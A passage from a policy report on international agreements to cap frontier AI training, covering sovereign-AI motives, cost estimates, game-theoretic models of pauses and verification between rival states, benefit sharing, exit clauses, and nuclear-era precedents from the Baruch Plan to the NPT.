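The projects that adapt foreign models would be less affected at first, because Scher and colleagues would permit up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. However, these projects depend on foreign companies releasing new models. If no new models were released after 2026, a government that wanted a model with better Khmer or Swahili could still add data, but it could not start from a stronger base model. A line at 10²⁵ FLOP would allow both kinds of project, but it would still stop France's Mistral from repeating its largest known training run.

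### Why governments want their own model

The strongest argument for a national model is security of supply, and events in June 2026 made it much more concrete. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that on 12 June the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses lost access in the middle of their work. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners, and on 1 July international users got Fable back with tighter safeguards. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

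Woodward and Rogoyski compare national AI programmes to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though most of its governments were American allies, and Russia and China built theirs. On this view, promises of access don't satisfy governments because the state that makes them could later break them.

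Export controls also let the supplier demand concessions. The UAE, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Governments also have economic reasons to build their own models. Foreign developers neglect small languages, and companies that lose access to good models fall behind competitors that keep it. Some governments are building models for particular industries. CNAS lists one for shipbuilding in South Korea and another for finance in Taiwan.

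However, most of these aims do not require a country to train frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments store the weights of good open models and own enough hardware to run them, so that nobody can switch the models off. They estimate that this would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting a model to a national language would cost under $10 million. They worry most that China or the United States might restrict future open models, so that the stored ones fall behind.

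An agreement that banned all training above a line would reduce the worry that stored models would fall behind, since no stronger models would appear. The case for a national frontier model is therefore weaker under a ban than in a race. Some of the case would remain, because closed American models would keep whatever lead they had when training stopped, and the United States could still cut off access to them. The case would be stronger again if an international body trained new models above the line, because governments would then have to trust that body to share them.

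### The price of staying at the frontier

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to an independent frontier model. Their argument rests mainly on cost, and the evidence for their figures varies in quality.

The best-supported figures are for the growth in training costs, which rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 and 3.5-fold a year from 2020, according to Epoch AI. A 2024 paper by Ben Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest run would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. xAI may have passed that mark in 2025, since Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $1.3 billion at the prices used earlier.

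For hardware, Woodward and Rogoyski give $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips and almost $40 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre. They rely largely on a web article by Deluair Consultancy, but their figures are reasonably close to Epoch AI's estimate for the New Carlisle site. Epoch AI puts that site at $35 billion, which works out at $32 billion per gigawatt, or $5 billion for the capacity of 100,000 H100s.

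Woodward and Rogoyski also say that a country could now reproduce a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 for less than $10 million. Their sources include a blog post from a company called GPUnex, but a better source also supports the claim. In a 2024 paper, Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a more than twentyfold reduction over three years. The costs of storing and adapting models are Woodward and Rogoyski's own order-of-magnitude estimates.

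*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates the cost of each coming generation of frontier models in 2023 dollars. The final column below adds national commitments of about the same size as the cluster.

| Generation | One training run | The cluster to run it on | Comparable national commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion | Britain's planned national supercomputer (£750 million) |
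| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion | South Korea's frontier project; one EU gigafactory |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion | South Korea's whole 2027 budget for AI, chips and data centres; Huawei's Horinger site as projected for 2028 |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion | HUMAIN's whole plan; the whole of InvestAI |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | Over $1 trillion | None |

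Belfield wrote in September 2024, so the figures from GPT-5 onwards were predictions based on cost trends and companies' investment plans. The names are only a guide to scale. GPT-5 used about three times GPT-4's compute, far less than the hundredfold steps between earlier generations. At the prices used earlier, its final run cost about $170 million, which is within Belfield's range. The table is most useful for showing that a government that buys one generation's cluster has to spend ten times as much on the next. South Korea's 2027 budget, InvestAI and HUMAIN seem to match the later rows only because the table compares a single cluster with a whole programme.

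Belfield concludes that countries should share the cost. He proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. If the United States refused, he thinks the allies could threaten to build their own, using Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls this very much a second-best alternative. An agreement that reserved the frontier would prevent the allies from using this threat and remove each country's option to build alone.

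Belfield's table estimates the cost of reaching a frontier that keeps moving, but a treaty would probably set a fixed line, which would become cheaper to cross. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $260 million at the prices used earlier. If AI chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year and prices fall accordingly, the same run will cost about $70 million in five years. More governments could then afford to cross the line, so the treaty would require more of them to give up something they could otherwise do.

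Countries can also aim to stay within a year of the frontier instead of level with it, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro. At the prices used earlier, that model's final run cost about $25 million. If final runs account for 10–23% of research compute, as Denain and Wu found, total research compute would cost roughly $110–260 million. Several governments in the table could afford that. South Korea's frontier project has a similar aim, as the ministry wants it to match leading Chinese open models.

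Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a determined state can always build last year's model, but they doubt that such a model is enough to defend against cyberattacks. They cite a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026. Kimi K3 was given 41 recent flaws in web-browser software and never used one to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models averaged about twenty successes. The gap between open and closed models may therefore be much larger for some tasks than a general index suggests. The $260 million would also buy less if the leaders had to stop, because followers would have less to copy.

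### What budgets cannot show

Many announced sums have not been spent. CNAS warns that its totals mix roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the original documents often don't distinguish them. In June 2026, *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026) reported an $880 billion plan for chip factories, data centres and robots. The South Korean government's 2027 budget for AI, chips and data centres is $16 billion, less than 2% of that. The two figures cover different things, and companies such as Samsung would presumably provide much of the larger one, but using $880 billion as the measure of national effort would be badly misleading.

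Budgets are also a poor guide to computing power. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and somewhat more than 4,000 Blackwell chips, or up to $885,000 per chip. South Korea has allocated about $290,000 per chip for its new cluster. Huawei's Horinger site cost $79,000 per H100 equivalent. Differences in chip speed are too small to explain this range, so the larger budgets must cover much besides chips.

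It is even harder to tell what the hardware is for. Infrastructure made up 80% of new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026, and governments often want it for running models on sensitive data. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain is buying capacity to run and test models and does not claim to be seeking parity with the frontier. Counting such spending as frontier training would greatly exaggerate the activity an agreement would stop. But the same chips can usually train models too. Abu Dhabi's 4,000 Blackwell chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months, so a government can gain the ability to cross a line without ever listing a training run in its budget.

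Some of these options already depend on another country's consent. More than three-fifths of the projects CNAS tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. A government whose frontier plans require American export licences would be giving up less than one might assume from its budget, because the US government could block those plans without a treaty. It may still object to formally giving up the option, as several states without enrichment plants did over nuclear fuel.

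## Formal models of when an agreement pays for each side

A government that gives up frontier AI, as present work or as a future option, gets a lower risk of catastrophe in return. In the simplest formal account, it joins an agreement if that reduction is worth more to it than the benefits it forgoes plus the cost of monitoring:

ΔP × V > B + M

ΔP is how much a side lowers the probability of catastrophe by joining, and V is the loss it would suffer in a catastrophe. B is the value of the AI it gives up, only part of which shows up in company accounts. M is the burden of monitoring, including the possible exposure of secrets to inspectors.

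Two countries that agree about the danger can still have different values of ΔP, the reduction in risk that results from a country's own signature. There would probably be no agreement without both the United States and China, so each can count the whole reduction. A country with no frontier programme gets most of the reduction whether it signs or not, so it can count only what its signature adds, for example by closing off a place where companies might move.

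### An illustrative example with three lines

The numbers in this table are invented. Each cell is the value of the avoided risk minus the forgone benefits and the monitoring cost, and one unit is the same amount of money for every country.

| Line | Leader | Follower | Country with no frontier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 − 10 − 3 = −1: stays out | 12 − 5 − 3 = +4: joins | 4 − 5 − 1 = −2: stays out |
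| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 − 5 − 2 = +2: joins | 9 − 4 − 2 = +3: joins | 3 − 1 − 1 = +1: joins |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 − 3 − 2 = −1: stays out | 4 − 1 − 2 = +1: joins | 1 − 0 − 1 = 0: indifferent |

The leader refuses the lowest line because it would lose too much, and the highest line because that one would remove too little risk to justify the inspections. The country with no frontier programme refuses only the lowest line, which would stop it from training even a modest national model. All three accept the middle line, but that depends on how dangerous they think AI is. If the leader valued the avoided risk at 6 instead of 9, it would refuse the middle line too.

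### Gan's model of a pause between two rivals

The condition above assumes that everyone who joins complies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) drops that assumption and asks how long a pause between two rivals could last if each could secretly break it. Gan tests Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal in *AI 2040*, which would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 under an agreement made in 2029. Plan A would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

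The players are a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which is called diffusion. At first, 81% of its progress comes from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

Each country either pauses or advances, with these payoffs:

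| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

In a joint pause, for example, each country has a 90% chance of surviving to receive a benefit worth 3, and pausing reduces its payoff by 0.2, so its expected payoff is 2.5. In a race, the chance of survival is 60% and development reduces the payoff by 0.8, so the expected payoff is 1.0. Each country therefore gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, but a country that cheats and gets away with it does even better.

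Suppose inspectors uncover a secret programme at a rate of m findings a month, and the other country has w months in which a response would still work. The cheater escapes detection with probability e^(−mw) and gets 3.2. If it is caught, the other country restarts development and both get 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw), which means m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months. In general, cooperation is possible when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

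At the start of the pause, the follower's catch-up time, w, is 12 months and the agreement works. But Gan assumes that the world's compute keeps doubling every six months while development is paused, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to close the same gap. Its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

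| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
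| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's illustration, it cuts the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6 and lets the agreement survive with a shorter response time. The model stops applying after month 31.8, because the example's 36-month pause would then end before a cheater could catch up. Under the same equations, an agreement with half-price monitoring could last about three years in a longer pause, well short of Plan A's five.

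### Which assumptions produce these dates

The model includes very little of B. Pausing costs 0.2, racing costs 0.8, and the difference counts as a gain from cooperation, as if frontier AI were mainly an expense. If each country also lost a benefit of just 0.25 by pausing, about 8% of the 3 units at stake, the agreement would never start under Gan's formula. The durations are therefore probably too long for countries whose companies expect large profits from new models.

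Continued growth in compute is also an assumption. If an agreement stopped the stock of chips from growing, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months instead of shrinking. This is a good argument for limiting chips as well as training runs, but limiting chips would add to the losses of chip makers and data-centre builders.

In this model, the cheapest monitoring sufficient for deterrence at the start of the pause would catch only 32% of secret programmes in time. Catching 90% would require six times as much monitoring and cost 5.2 units, over three times the whole gain from cooperating.

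In the model, being overtaken also counts as a disaster in itself. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would fall behind for a time but still be first to reach AI that outperforms top experts. Cheating would then matter only if a temporary lead were useful, for example in a conflict.

The payoffs are based on milder risks than those in the scenario they accompany. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% for a single frontier developed at full speed, and Gan gets 80% when a rival is racing too. At that level of risk, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breach by joining the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. It becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the 75% is lowered to 25%, cooperation is worth less and lasts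 until month 0.1.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a simpler model that uses some of the same quantities. In this model, an agreement is more stable if defecting first adds little to a country's chance of winning the race, and if the agreement greatly reduces risk. The other country can limit the defector's gain by abandoning the agreement as soon as it detects a breach. This may not work if the agreement relies on restrictions built into chips, because the defector may have prepared a way around them while the other country still has to disable its own.

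### Growth against the risk of catastrophe

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supplies the forgone benefits that Gan's game mostly omits. Suppose advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g each year and carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, it is worth using at a yearly risk of 1% but not at 2%. The switch comes at about 1.7%.

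As people get richer, v rises, so at some point society should stop. That point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same utility, Jones finds that at a yearly extinction risk of 1% society should continue for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

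Longer lives change the result more than extra wealth does. In a second version, where the extinction risk comes all at once, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI only speeds up growth and 29% if it also halves the death rate. An agreement that exempts medical AI would therefore preserve an especially valuable part of B, if the exemption covers the models that medicine needs.

The model also suggests that poorer countries would ask for more before giving up AI. With the higher risk aversion, people who consume half as much as Americans have a v of 2.5, so they would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for the same growth. A poor country could therefore reasonably refuse the agreement even if it shared the American estimate of the danger.

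Jones has a single planner decide for everyone, so there is no rival who might continue development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a more detailed model of delay that also has one planner but includes a limit that stands in for a rival. Gan examines whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a delay of at most 12 months. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

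Gan takes a reference value for this productivity from the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the true value could be below 57% of the reference, no policy can guarantee both promises. If it is at least 69%, a company can keep both by putting all its compute into safety research for a year, then following its original development schedule a year late, with all spare compute still going to safety. Whether any policy can guarantee both promises between those two values is an open question.

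This policy cuts the risk of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. That figure is low only because services grow so fast in the model that most of their value comes later. Customers would get no services at all for the first 30 months, so a government facing an election in two years would see a total loss. If the regulator could rule out anything below the reference productivity, the smallest loss under such a policy would be 4.1% over five years, although customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years.

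A company could avoid the delay altogether by taking the extra safety compute only from customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), this reduces services by 11.5% during the development period and lowers the risk from 75% to 51%.

### Why the models cannot supply the sizes

These models help identify which quantities matter and whether each one helps or hurts an agreement. Without a model, few people would guess that an agreement could fail while the visible gap between two countries stayed the same, or that halving the cost of inspections might matter more than a longer lead.

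The sizes of the models' inputs have to come from outside the models, and most have no available source. Gan says there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much countries value survival and control. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". Estimates of the overall danger range from medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers to the AI Futures Project's 75%.

The risk estimate seems to matter most. Jones values an American life at about $10 million. At that value, reducing the chance that everyone dies by one in a thousand is worth $10,000 a person, or about $3.4 trillion for the whole country. That is over twice the largest estimate given earlier for the fall in Anthropic's market value. Anyone who thinks an agreement would reduce the risk that much should probably accept most of the commercial losses described so far, though someone who thinks it would achieve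 nothing shouldn't accept any of them.

However, governments do not make decisions this way. They rarely spend as much on remote risks as the value of a life implies, and they are influenced by factors the equations leave out, such as prestige and distrust of inspectors. A government is also not a single player, and its finance ministry, army and technology ministry may each weigh the gains and losses differently. Even in Gan's model, two countries that would both gain from an agreement may race, because racing is the best response to a rival who races.

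### Shares, access and compensation

Negotiators can change each side's net gain without moving the line, by having leading countries share the benefits of AI. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three things these countries could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished models, and money from AI profits or taxes. A country would get its share only while it complied with the agreement. In the illustrative example, the country with no frontier programme would accept the lowest line if its share were worth more than 2 units.

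Sharing resources could weaken the agreement it is meant to support. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement to start at the baseline monitoring cost. Sharing training methods would also speed up diffusion. Dennis and colleagues list increased risk among the objections to sharing, along with the possibility that powerful countries would use the benefits to coerce others. Sharing money seems safer, as long as the recipient doesn't spend it on chips.

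Guaranteed access to the reserved models is closer to what most governments want. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership that would build or acquire advanced models and distribute them. They suggest that access could persuade countries to take part, but warn that the most useful models may also be the easiest to misuse.

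Since the American cut-off of June 2026, governments have had reason to discount a promise of access. If the access is worth 3 units and a government sees an even chance that someone will withdraw it, it should value the promise at 1.5, too little to cover a shortfall of 2. Promises of reactor fuel have raised similar doubts. AI governance also has no systematic mechanism for sharing benefits, according to *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025). Under an outright ban, the only access anyone could offer would be to existing models.

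Compensation can bring in a reluctant country if the others gain enough to pay for it. At the lowest line in the example, the follower could cover the leader's shortfall of 1 and the third country's shortfall of 2 and still have 1 left. If the United States is the leader and China the follower, China would be paying the United States to stop, which neither government seems likely to propose. Payments within a country are easier to arrange. They might win over the companies that bear most of the national loss, though they would not reduce that loss.

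Keeping an agreement going may require a payment in the other direction. In Gan's model, only the follower grows more tempted to cheat. If the leader paid it 0.1 units at the end of the pause, on condition that it had complied, cooperation would last until about month 22 instead of month 18.9, according to the formula. Paying in advance would not help, because the follower could keep the money and still cheat.

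Countries can also penalise those that stay out of an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal by Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify countries' compliance with international standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. For a country that buys its AI abroad, this threat might outweigh all other considerations, but it would work only if the main suppliers took part.

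### Staged entry and a way out

Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full agreement. This would let governments learn what monitoring costs before they give up anything large. But early stages don't guarantee later ones. In the example, all three countries would sign at 10²⁶ FLOP, but two would then refuse to move down to 10²⁴ unless their estimate of the risk had changed. Meanwhile, the investment that could be stranded would keep growing.

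An end date reduces a country's loss from a ban. If the country forgoes the same benefit every year and discounts the future at 3% a year, it loses 14% as much under a five-year ban as under a permanent one. The share would be smaller if the forgone benefit grew each year. An end date may also reduce what the country gains from the ban, because the danger could return when the ban expires.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares ways to end a compute limit signed by China and the members of NATO. A fixed end date is easy to verify but does not depend on whether AI has become safe. Developers who expected the limit to lapse would spend its last months preparing for a rush. A test based on progress in safety would be more accurate, but nobody yet knows what it should require. None of the earlier treaties the paper surveys, including the Strategic Arms Reduction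 Treaty (START) and the Paris Agreement, sets criteria for ending once it has achieved its purpose.

Finke therefore recommends a fixed term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This arrangement preserves more national sovereignty than giving a council of experts the final word, which Finke expects to matter because governments' views of AI will probably change quickly.

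A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit. The fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is around four months, so members would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. START required six months' notice and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

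Four months' notice would be too long when another member cheats. If the leader had to give that much notice before restarting, cooperation in Gan's baseline would be possible only until about month 4, instead of month 18.9. The treaty would need a separate and much faster procedure for breaches. But a government that wants to leave for other reasons could also use a fast exit, so the treaty would have to specify who decides whether a breach has occurred.

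## Nuclear cases from 1946 to 1980

Negotiators can offer payments, stages and exit clauses, but whether these help depends on why a government refuses. It might refuse because it already has plants, expects to have an industry or objects to unequal treatment, or for reasons unrelated to industry. The nuclear record has the most evidence on this, because governments argued for decades over which activities a country should do without. For each episode below, it helps to ask what a country was to give up, what that was then worth commercially, what others offered in return and what happened.

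Most of the disputes after the first one concerned enrichment and reprocessing, the two fuel-cycle steps that can yield either reactor fuel or bomb material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Reactor fuel needs 3.5–5% and weapons-grade uranium at least 90%, but the same centrifuges can make both (Neame 2010, *Strengthening the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime in the 21st Century*). Reprocessing separates plutonium and leftover uranium from spent reactor fuel. Two to six kilograms of high-grade plutonium are enough for a bomb.

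### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The plan kept most of the consultants' division between safe and dangerous activities. Baruch added a requirement that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

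Baruch had already made one commercial concession before the negotiations started. Mining companies had lobbied him against the consultants' plan for internationally run uranium mines. Theirs was the only objection from an existing business with money at stake. One executive told him that an international administration would upset wages and be very hard to manage. A member of Baruch's team argued that countries would not accept international ownership where uranium was a by-product of other valuable mining. Baruch therefore asked only for "dominion" over the ore, a vague term that allowed national and private mining to continue under supervision.

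Almost nothing else on the list of dangerous activities made money. No reactor generated electricity until 1951, and the first Soviet nuclear power station, opened in 1954, produced only 5,000 kilowatts. The Soviet Union would have given up the option of a fully national nuclear industry. It would also have lost its secret bomb programme and much of its general secrecy, because the international body would have surveyed uranium deposits and its inspectors would have had free access.

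In return, the United States would eventually hand over its plants and knowledge, and it would dispose of its bombs once the controls worked. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, American officials saw the bomb as their answer to Soviet troops in Europe after US forces had rapidly demobilised.

*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946) relayed a Soviet press report that Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had announced their approval of the plan by 19 June. The same day, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that states ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones.

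Gromyko set out the economic objection in a speech on 5 March 1947 (UN Security Council, *Security Council official records, 2nd year*, 1947). He called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would lead to interference in states' internal affairs. He argued that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority that would run the control body, and would not put its economy in that majority's hands. In autumn 1948, his colleague Andrei Vyshinsky told the General Assembly that the control body "could very easily paralyse the development of many countries".

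This objection had some substance, because a government that planned its whole economy would have found it especially hard to let an outside body decide where its largest reactors went. The fear of a hostile majority was also reasonable, since the Commission approved the plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

Soviet internal papers, however, suggest that the main motive was security. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, notes that Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

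A second document, *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), can be compared more directly with the public speeches. It gives Soviet diplomats internal instructions on a scheme that would assign each country a quota of atomic production. The drafters saw no point in quotas while the United States could still use its bombs, and they expected any control body to become an Anglo-American tool against the Soviet Union. They did not mention harm to Soviet industry. This omission doesn't prove that economic concerns were secondary, because quotas alone would not have put Soviet plants under foreign ownership, though the drafters expected the demand for ownership to continue. But if the Soviet Union had mainly wanted to protect its economy, it would probably have shown more interest in a scheme that left industry in national hands.

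The argument over inspection fits the same explanation. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In later talks, Soviet diplomats were willing to accept periodic visits to declared plants but offered almost nothing on searches for hidden plants, because such searches could have exposed the bomb programme.

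According to OSTI, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's version by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948, and ten months later Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb. The talks failed over weapons, so reserving fewer activities would probably not have saved the plan. For the same reason, the talks never really tested the consultants' fear that too wide a tier would prevent agreement.

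### Civilian industry and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, reserved much less. It allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons and required every other member to renounce them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its civilian nuclear work. No civilian plant had to close, so the commercial cost to countries such as West Germany, Japan and Italy was indirect.

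Their governments and companies still took it seriously. West Germany was just beginning to export power reactors, with a sale to Argentina in 1968, and all three countries expected nuclear power to replace imported fuel. Industrialists worried that inspectors would leak trade secrets or slow down production, while competitors in the weapon states would face no inspections. West Germany and Italy also belonged to Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, which already had its own inspectors. Franz Josef Strauss, the West German finance minister, compared the draft treaty to the Treaty of Versailles.

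The negotiators met these objections with a series of changes and side promises:

- Article III requires inspections to avoid hampering members' economic or technological development. The preamble also supports the use of instruments at "certain strategic points", an approach West Germany favoured because inspectors would not need to roam through a whole plant.
- States could negotiate inspection agreements as a group, so Euratom kept a role. Japan later obtained comparable terms.
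- In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA.
- The treaty would run for 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. West Germany and Italy had objected to an unlimited term.

All three countries had signed by February 1970, but West Germany and Italy did not ratify until 1975, after the Euratom agreement was in place, and Japan did not ratify until 1976. Industrial concerns were only one reason for the delay. Willy Brandt's government signed within weeks of taking office in West Germany, which suggests that domestic politics mattered, and Japan had to consider China's new nuclear weapons. Still, the concessions addressed the industrial complaints while requiring the weapon states to give up little. They mostly reduced unequal treatment and protected future business, because the treaty did not threaten any existing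 civilian plant.

### What Article IV leaves open

Article IV was the main promise to civilian industry. Its first paragraph protects members' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and as long as they comply with the treaty's ban on spreading weapons. In the second, members agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Neither paragraph mentions enrichment or reprocessing.

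The omission leaves two questions that are often confused. The first is whether a member may enrich or reprocess. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that the treaty generally permits both as long as the purpose isn't weapons. During the negotiations, the United States told other governments that they could enrich uranium under IAEA inspection, and in 1968 the Johnson administration told the Senate the same. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Scheinman, 2004) goes slightly further, saying that proponents of the right to peaceful use understood from the start that it presumptively covered the whole fuel cycle.

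The other question is whether countries that have the technology must share it. Many developing countries read the "fullest possible exchange" as a promise of access and regard export controls on these technologies as a breach of it. Goodman rejects this reading. The negotiators did not adopt amendments from several governments that would have named rights to fuel-cycle technology or obliged others to supply fuel. The United States also said that the article would not override export laws or force anyone to sell.

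The record of rejected amendments is strong evidence on access, even though Goodman worked for the US State Department for 30 years and the reading suits the suppliers. The record is weaker evidence against a right to enrich at home, because negotiators can omit a right they think the general wording already covers.

The vague wording helped the treaty attract signatures because governments with opposite expectations could accept it. When suppliers later tried to limit enrichment and reprocessing, they were asking other countries to give up activities that those countries believed the treaty let them keep. An AI agreement that promised "peaceful use" without defining which training runs qualified could postpone the same kind of dispute.

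### Enrichment offers and the sale to Brazil

The first dispute of the 1970s was between the United States and several European allies that wanted their own uranium enrichment plants. The United States dominated the supply of enriched uranium, and in 1971 it offered to share its technology if the buyers formed a multinational consortium, accepted inspections and avoided competing directly with American enrichment. The consortium also had to commit to building a plant before it could see the secret information needed to judge whether the plant was worth building.

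Scheinman reports that the Europeans accepted the idea of multinational ownership but refused to buy on those terms. They suspected that the United States wanted to head off a competitor. A more generous offer followed in 1974 and included centrifuges, which cost less to build and run than the older diffusion plants. Scheinman thinks the Europeans would have welcomed it three years earlier, but by 1974 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had started one enrichment company, URENCO, and France was leading a second, EURODIF. The earlier offer also made Europeans suspicious of later American proposals that really were about weapons.

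Also in 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new enrichment orders because its capacity was fully booked. It made some existing contracts conditional, including those for Brazilian reactors. In June 1975 Brazil agreed to buy up to eight power reactors, an enrichment plant and a pilot reprocessing plant from West Germany. The press estimated the deal's value at $4 billion or more, and it was expected to provide years of work for West German reactor builders, which had too few orders at home.

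The United States pressed both governments to drop the enrichment and reprocessing plants. By agreeing, West Germany would have risked a large signed contract, and Brazil would have given up independent control of its future fuel supply. The suspended orders had made any American promise of fuel a poor substitute for that control. Brazil also had objections that a guaranteed fuel supply would not have resolved. It had refused to join the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, and Scheinman attributes its resistance to fuel-cycle limits partly to the prestige of mastering advanced technology.

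West Germany went ahead with the sale, but in June 1977 it announced that it would not export any more reprocessing plants for the time being. It gave up possible future sales but kept its existing contract, much as AI companies would keep their existing models under an existing-model exemption. West Germany had also arranged for URENCO to supply Brazil's fuel, which required the consent of all three of URENCO's partner governments. The Dutch government withheld its consent until Brazil agreed to put any plutonium from the fuel into an acceptable international storage scheme.

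Much of the deal the two governments had defended was never carried out. Only one of the eight reactors had started up by 2000, the reprocessing plant was never built, and the West German enrichment method proved uncompetitive. Brazil remained interested in enrichment despite the deal's commercial failure, and its navy later ran a secret programme that developed centrifuges.

### The turn against reprocessing and the Tokai compromise

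In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Until then, most governments had assumed that every large nuclear programme would reprocess its spent fuel to recover plutonium. The plutonium could replace some of the uranium in ordinary reactors, and governments expected it to fuel breeder reactors later, which produce more fissile material than they consume.

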